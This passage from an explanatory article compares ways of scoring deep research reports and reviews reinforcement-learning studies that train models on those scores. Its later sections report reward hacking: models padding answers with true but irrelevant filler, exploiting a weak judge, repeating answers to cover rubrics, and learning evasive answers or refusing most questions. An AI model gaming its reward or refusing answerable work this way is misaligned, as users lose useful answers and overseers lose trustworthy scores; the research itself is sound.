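Each of the three reports ranks first under some of the scores. With a target of 100, including the 30 claims that are no more likely to be true than false raises $F_1@K$.

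### MiroEval's systems re-ranked

The counts in *MiroEval* show how much this matters for real systems. Dividing each system's total claims by the 70 text-only tasks gives an average report, to which the formulas can be applied. The table shows six of the 13 systems, with their rank among all 13 in brackets. Unknown claims count as unsupported in the $F_1@K$ columns. The last two columns subtract three points per error, first leaving out unknown claims and then counting them as errors.

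| System | $F_1@30$ | $F_1@60$ | Right − 3 × wrong | Right − 3 × (wrong + unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.91 (1) | 0.81 (5) | 40.4 (2) | 19.1 (1) |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 0.90 (2) | 0.85 (1) | 46.6 (1) | 17.8 (2) |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 0.89 (3) | 0.80 (6) | 39.9 (3) | 11.2 (3) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.85 (5) | 0.82 (4) | 34.5 (6) | −5.0 (7) |
| ChatGLM | 0.84 (6) | 0.83 (2) | 33.7 (7) | −8.4 (8) |
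| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.84 (8) | 0.82 (3) | 35.2 (5) | −10.6 (9) |

With a target of 30, every system in the table has full recall, so the most precise one ranks first. With a target of 60, OpenAI's system falls to fifth because it averages only about 48 supported claims per report. ChatGLM moves up to second even though it makes more than three times as many wrong claims.

The values 30 and 60 are arbitrary, and the usual ways of choosing $K$ give different results. Song and colleagues set it at the median number of claims. The median of the 13 averages is about 64, and at that target MiroThinker-H1 has a clear lead. Luo and colleagues, who use the same metric, describe $K$ as the median number of *supported* claims. That would be about 49 here, and MiroThinker-H1 and OpenAI's system would be practically tied at 0.90.

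Calculating scores for each report and then averaging them, as Song and colleagues do, could change the ranking. Suppose half of a system's reports have 20 supported claims and the other half have 80. The average is 50 claims, which gives a recall at 60 of 0.83. But averaging the separate recalls of 0.33 and 1 gives 0.67, because the surplus in the long reports can't make up for the short ones. The choice of method affects precision more for some systems than others, according to the published scores. Manus's precision is 72.6% when averaged over reports and 75.2% when calculated from its totals, while the two figures for OpenAI's system are nearly identical.

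### The case for and against one number

A single number helps when one system is more accurate and another more complete, because a buyer still has to pick one. Training methods usually need a single value to maximize. A composite score also gives some protection against cheating. A report with a single safe claim can get perfect precision, and one with 400 mostly wrong claims can get perfect recall, but neither scores well on the harmonic mean of the two.

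The objection is that a composite score contains a judgement about how much errors and omissions harm the reader, and usually nobody has made that judgement deliberately. An evaluator who adopts $F_1@K$ accepts a break-even probability of 0.36 for the report described above. Someone asked directly whether a report should include claims that are probably false would be unlikely to choose that figure.

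On the short questions in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark of factual knowledge, the ranking of two models depends on whether the score treats declining to answer differently from answering wrongly. Models answered from memory and could decline. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7%, so o3 ranks higher on accuracy. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about one fewer right answer and ten fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 ranks higher on the benchmark's F1 score, 59.7 to 57.6, and would lead by much more if the score subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

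How much an error matters depends on what the reader will do with the report. Suppose a doctor asks for a brief on whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, and intends to act on it the same day. A wrong claim could harm the patient, so the doctor might want only claims with at least a 90% chance of being right, which corresponds to a penalty of nine points per error. In the example with 100 candidate claims, the best report for this doctor would include only the 40 claims most likely to be right.

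By contrast, for a student surveying an unfamiliar field, a false lead might waste half an hour, since the student will read the important sources anyway, while a missing line of research could go unnoticed for months. A penalty of a quarter of a point per error might be about right, which means including any claim with more than a 20% chance of being right, preferably marked as uncertain. This student would want all 100 claims, so a benchmark that ranks systems with one formula can't be right for both readers.

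The brief for the doctor would also be dangerous if it left out a serious interaction between the two drugs. The doctor needs high accuracy throughout and full coverage of a short list of risks, and no fixed trade-off between precision and the amount of content can represent both needs. A rubric that weights those risks heavily comes closer, as long as the evaluator also checks the remaining claims.

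For research and general comparisons, a composite score seems easiest to justify as a summary shown next to the scores it combines, with the formula and any target stated. Publishing only the composite discards too much information.

### Alternatives to a composite score

An alternative is to publish both scores. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reports citation accuracy and the number of supported citations per task as separate metrics, using the same formulas as DeepResearch Bench. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* gives precision, recall at K and $F_1@K$ together, and Chaganti argues for reporting faithfulness, recall and their product. Readers can then weight the scores to suit their needs, though no weights are necessary when one system is better on both.

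An evaluator can also set a minimum for one score and rank by the other. This suits readers who know what level of error they can tolerate but can't say how many right claims would make up for an error. In *MiroEval*, ChatGLM has the most right claims of all 13 systems, but if the evaluator requires a precision of at least 75%, only OpenAI's system and the three MiroThinker agents qualify. Among those four, MiroThinker-H1 has the most right claims. A minimum of 82% leaves only OpenAI's system. The drawback is that a small difference in precision can exclude a system. A minimum of 80% would exclude MiroThinker-1.7, which scored 79.4%, although a gap that small could easily disappear with another set of tasks.

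A third option is to compare reports directly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, collected reports from nine systems on 40 tasks. A judge first checks each report separately against fixed criteria, mainly for whether it covers what the task requires. It then compares reports in pairs on the quality of their evidence, reasoning, synthesis and readability, linking to the relevant passages in each. The judge can also have a claim checked if the comparison depends on it. The comparison can take account of differences that nobody listed in advance. For example, one report on Japan's market for elderly consumers might analyse how uncertain the forecasts are, while another might describe different groups of customers.

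The method agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. Asking a judge to compare the two full reports agreed on 67, so the benefit of the more elaborate procedure is uncertain. The scoring methods of the benchmarks that the tasks came from agreed on only 51. The new method correctly predicted none of the seven pairs that people had called a tie. In a separate test with edited reports, it recognised 32 of 40 improvements but only 19 of 40 versions that people had confirmed were worse.

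Direct comparison is weakest on integrity. The judge agreed with people 79% of the time on reasoning but only 59% on evidence, and giving it the results of the claim checks didn't change overall agreement. The gap may arise because a reader comparing two reports can see which argument is better developed but not which figures are wrong. Direct comparison therefore can't replace checking individual claims.

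It also doesn't avoid the problem of weights. To rank the nine systems, Wu and colleagues calculate a total score that gives 30% each to meeting the task's requirements and to evidence, and 20% each to insight and readability. OpenAI's system came first with 83.1 and LongCat second with 82.6. Moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat first. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, the Chinese company that develops LongCat, so they did not choose weights that favoured their own system, but the lead is too small to mean much either way.

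Comparing every pair of reports is also expensive. Nine systems make 36 pairs per task, and 18 would make 153. The full evaluation used at least 688 million tokens, the word fragments that language model providers charge for. Comparing a new system with only a few of the existing ones costs less. In a test on earlier results, comparing each new report with two others instead of six used 64% fewer tokens and changed the new system's total by about 0.3 points on average.

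## What happens when models are trained on these scores

Developers can use a score to train a model as well as to rank finished systems. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. Most of the studies below use a variant in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model increasingly does whatever raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the answers get no better.

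Training is therefore a severe test of a score's design. A formula that gives credit for filler may still rank existing systems sensibly, because nobody built them to exploit it. But a model trained on that formula has thousands of chances to produce filler by accident and be rewarded for it.

Developers of deep research systems already train on combined scores. *QUEST* (2026) describes a research agent trained on a rubric reward and a fact-checking reward together. Before this training, GPT-5-mini adds a link after each factual claim in the example reports, so the agent learns the citation format that the fact-checking reward later reinforces. In *Thomson*, a judge splits each report once into a list of claims, which both the factuality and relevance rewards use. A separate reward measures rubric coverage, with different weights for "required" and "helpful" items.

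Most of the experiments that isolate the effect of each score use small models that answer without searching. These models can't look up a fact they are unsure of, so they can often avoid an error only by leaving the claim out. A research agent can also check the claim, so the results may not fully apply to it.

### Accuracy alone

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. For long answers, the reward was 1 if the reference material supported every claim and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for garbled text and up to 0.2 for thin content, so the reward depended mostly on accuracy.

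A penalty of 0.2 is too small to make a detailed answer worthwhile. Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right. A four-claim answer has an 81% chance of containing no errors, so its expected reward is about 0.61 after the full penalty for thin content. A 20-claim answer incurs no penalty but has only a 36% chance of containing no errors, so its expected reward is 0.36.

The table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were right.

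| Test | Answers with no errors | Share of claims right | Claims per answer | Right claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On the biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, the shorter answers were clearly better. Wrong claims fell from about 12 per answer to 2, and the number of correct claims rose slightly. On the other two tests, the model was already fairly accurate, and its answers lost a lot of correct content along with a few errors. MiMo-7B's answers lost correct claims on all three tests.

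An answer with no claims also counted as error-free. The trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the biography requests, so refusals probably account for most of the 44.2%. Models seem to learn to refuse more easily than they learn to answer correctly. On short trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, but its share of right answers didn't rise much until after that.

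Wang and colleagues call the brief, uninformative answers an evasive strategy and tried two other ways to discourage them. In one, a judge gave each answer a bonus if it was more informative than the original model's answer. The bonus barely raised the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones.

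The other remedy was a score for claim count, equal to the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. The model trained with this score wrote more but had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The ratio counts every claim, so an invented detail raises it as much as a true one. Counting only supported claims might have reduced accuracy less.

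### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta had already built a reward around the number of supported claims. With $S$ supported claims out of $C$ claims checked, it is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{S}{C+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W.$$

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

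The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the terms and tested each version on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
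| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone did not make these answers brief, probably partly because the score adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with a single claim, which is right, scores only 0.5, while one with 30 claims, all right, scores 0.97. Wang and colleagues' reward does not favor longer answers in this way.

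The precision-and-detail version shows why relevance had to be added. It was the second-best model by the two claim-based measures, with the highest precision of all and far more supported claims than the untrained model. Yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers in 63% of comparisons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the trained model had raised both measures with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. An early version did the same when it answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law. A model can make many general statements with little risk of error, so precision and the number of supported claims can both rise while the answer gets worse.

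The relevance term largely fixed this, although winning the comparison added only 0.1 to the reward. When the weight on detail was higher, at $\lambda = 0.1$, the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07, nearly as much as winning the comparison. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds only 0.007.

This reward is also much stricter about doubtful claims than $F_1@K$. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, then, ignoring relevance, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's probability of being supported is above 0.73 with $\lambda = 0$, or 0.65 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Under $F_1@60$, the threshold is 0.30.

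The study's main model is the one trained on precision and relevance. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model named the wrong founder and made up a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out both claims and added the hospital's address. No human checked the results. The reward and the final test both use VERISCORE's method, though with different models as checkers, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to write claims that this kind of checker accepts.

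### Coverage alone

A reward that measures only rubric coverage has the opposite weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They distinguished two ways a model can gain points without improving.

One way a model can raise its score is to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one experiment on medical questions, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and three stronger judges checked the rubric items for which the model had just begun to receive credit. All three rejected the credit for 39% of these items early in training and 65% by the end. Often the item had asked for two things and the answer contained only one. With a better training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

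A model can also satisfy the rubric and neglect everything it omits. A better judge can't fix this, because the fault is in the rubric. After a model was trained with the better judge, the three strong judges preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

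Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same model and rubric collection, then added a precision term. They call their reward FORK. The table shows results on the medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Precision here means the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, which is stricter than the share of supported claims. The lengths appear to be in characters.

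| Reward | Recall (rubric coverage) | Precision | Win rate over untrained model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus two general rubric items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK, using F1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The coverage reward raised recall by more than half, but the answers became almost four times as long and lost nearly every comparison with the untrained model's. Training ran with a limit of 2,000 tokens, and the answers might have grown longer without it. In one example, a user asked whether allergies cause coughing. The trained model gave a complete answer, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered the question again under the heading "Detailed Information". It signed off once more and began a third answer.

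Adding rubric items that asked for correct and necessary content hardly helped. Each of these general items is one yes-or-no verdict among many, so an answer can fail it and make up the points on other items. FORK instead judges every sentence.

### How FORK measures precision

FORK splits an answer into units of about one sentence, and a language model marks which units contribute to each rubric item. Each item has one credit, which its matching units share equally. If $m_{ji}$ is 1 when unit $i$ contributes to item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_j$ is the number of units that contribute to item $j$, then the necessity credit of unit $i$ is

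$$c_i = \sum_{j} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j},$$

where the sum covers the items that at least one unit matches. The language model also sets a threshold for the answer, and a unit counts as necessary if its credit reaches that threshold. A separate check decides whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the share of units that pass both tests.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug has two items, the main side effects and who should not take it. An answer has six sentences. Four state the same side effect and get a quarter of a credit each, one names the people who should avoid the drug and gets full credit, and one describes the drug's chemistry and gets none. With a threshold of 0.5, only one of the six sentences counts as necessary, so precision is 1/6. If the model cuts three of the four repeated sentences, two of the remaining three count as necessary, and precision rises to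 2/3 with no loss of coverage.

The credits can undervalue useful text. Four sentences that each name a different side effect would also get a quarter of a credit each, so a high threshold would mark them all as unnecessary. A useful finding that the rubric doesn't mention gets no credit. Still, the credits seem to identify expendable text fairly well. When Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with those the method marked as unnecessary, rubric coverage barely fell until 40% of the sentences were gone.

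To combine precision $P$ with recall $R$, they compared an average with several versions of

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

which is the ordinary harmonic mean when $\beta = 1$ and gives more weight to recall when $\beta$ is larger.

| Combination used in training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| F1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| F1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
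| F2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the average barely improved its coverage over the untrained model's 22.6. With an average, the model could make up for low recall with precision, which was apparently easier to raise. Under F1, at a precision of 53 and a recall of 32.5, one more point of recall raises the score about as much as 2.7 more points of precision.

Training with F1.25 gave the best balance. It matched the recall from training with the coverage reward (35.8 against 35.7), with less than half the length and nearly twice the precision. Raising $\beta$ to 2 lowered precision further and did not improve recall, which suggests that the model had already included most of the correct information it could provide.

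These results are better evidence for FORK's effect on relevance and length than on accuracy. GPT-5.4 rated the FORK model's factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, against 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for the coverage-trained one. So FORK avoided most of the accuracy loss from coverage training but didn't make the model more accurate than before. The win rate also depends on the judge's prompt. With a different one, the same FORK model won 84.8% of comparisons instead of 68.0%. The coverage reward did less harm on science questions, where the model trained on it won 38.6% of comparisons and the model trained with FORK (using F1.25) won 61.5%.

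### Five methods on one model

Studies of this kind are hard to compare because each uses its own model, questions and judge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for making models more accurate and applied them all to one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | What its training favours |
|---|---|
| FLAME | On factual prompts, answers with higher precision |
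| FactAlign | Answers with an above-average $F_1@100$, and supported sentences |
| KnowRL | Right answers to short questions (+2), then refusals (+1), over wrong answers (−1) |
| FactGRPO | The reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit an estimate of whether the model knows the answer |

They then asked each model for 490 biographies and checked the claims with VERISCORE. They also recalculated precision and $F_1@K$ after a language model removed credit for claims that didn't answer the prompt.

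| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | $F_1@20$, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

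No method clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH has the highest precision but a low $F_1@20$, because its biographies average only three words, against 274 for the untrained model, and contain an average of 0.4 supported claims. The FAITH paper presents it as a general method, but the training examples are short answers to trivia questions, and the model apparently learned their length along with the facts.

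FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in $F_1@20$ is statistically significant, but it is not if $K$ is 23 instead of 20. On Alpaca-Fact, a second set of 248 everyday factual requests, precision was 0.624 for FactGRPO and 0.618 for the untrained model, and no method was significantly better. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO's accuracy was about 18 points below the untrained model's, and FAITH's was about 25 points below.

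KnowRL shows how a reward for caution can be set too high. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, the expected reward for trying is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, while the reward for refusing is 1. Trying therefore has the higher expected reward only if $p$ is above two thirds. In several training runs with altered settings, the model ended up refusing 97% or more of the questions, though this did not happen in the run that followed the published recipe. On 500 hard, short questions, KnowRL's released model correctly answered 5.7% of those it attempted, up from 2.0% before training. But the share it refused rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

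### Filler and the reward

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. In a first run, Amatya and colleagues trained a model without the relevance term. When the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, its answer stated that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. When the model was asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and received 0.67.

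Adding the relevance term in a second run changed little. The term can add at most 0.1, and the judge awarded it in about a third of cases, so it contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3. An off-topic answer with many true claims could therefore still score higher than an honest statement of ignorance.

The reward clearly favours filler, but it is less clear that training on it produced more filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one filler claim, which is at the low end for the methods that wrote full answers. The relevance filter removed 11% of the supported claims in FactGRPO's biographies and 12% of those in the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims and 20% of the untrained model's, which may be a weak sign of reward hacking.

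### How far the measurements move

Amatya and colleagues found that scoring decisions changed the results more than training did. None of the figures below comes from a change in the answers.

Excluding FAITH, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. $F_1@K$ also depended on the choice of $K$. When $K$ was set to the median number of claims, it ranged from 5 to 29 for biographies, depending on the group of models used. As $K$ increased over that range, the untrained model's score fell from 0.442 to 0.331.

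The source of evidence had the largest effect. When the checker used only the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search, precision fell by about 20 points, from 0.351 to 0.140 for the untrained model. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. FactGRPO also went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, so a researcher who used only Wikipedia could have reported that the training succeeded.

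Even the list of claims is unstable. When the researchers extracted claims from the same answers twice, the two lists matched exactly for fewer than half of the answers. The lists also included bare song titles and near-duplicates that each earned credit. Precision also depends on how the evaluator counts answers without any claims. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact is 0.101 if those answers count as zero and 0.781 if they are left out.

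To test the labels, two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both concluded that 24 of these were not really claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim, for a kappa of only 0.50. Where they agreed, VERISCORE's verdict matched theirs on 84% of claims.

VERISCORE erred mostly by rejecting claims it should have accepted. The two researchers agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, the model's precision would be about 0.57 instead of 0.35. This figure is rough because the sample was deliberately balanced and the rates cover only claims on which both researchers agreed. The relevance filter similarly erred mostly by removing relevant claims. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep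 a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so irrelevant claims may have lowered precision by little more than half the measured amount.

### The published gains and the reproduction

The reproduction of the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fell far short of the published gains. Both studies started from the same model, and each figure shows the change from before to after training.

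| Measure | Published | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Biographies, supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact, precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Alpaca-Fact, supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The reproduction doesn't refute the published result. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run can't show what happens when a model learns to raise its reward. They acknowledge that the run tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method.

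The other four methods also ran only once each, on an 8-billion-parameter model and with smaller budgets than in the original papers. Some did better in setups closer to the original ones. FactAlign's released model made about as many claims as the model it was trained from, but 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, FLAME produced slightly more accurate biographies than standard training did. But on a separate set of general instructions, a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard version's in only 37.7% of comparisons; the original paper reported 51.2%.

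Luo and colleagues, who developed calibration-aware generation, tested Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' approach by training four models with a VERISCORE reward, for comparison with their own method. The average $F_1@K$ over five sets of questions rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the original study, and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B. It fell slightly for the 4B and 8B Qwen models. The published gain for Llama is therefore probably not just a result of one laboratory's setup, though the same reward did little for other models of similar size.
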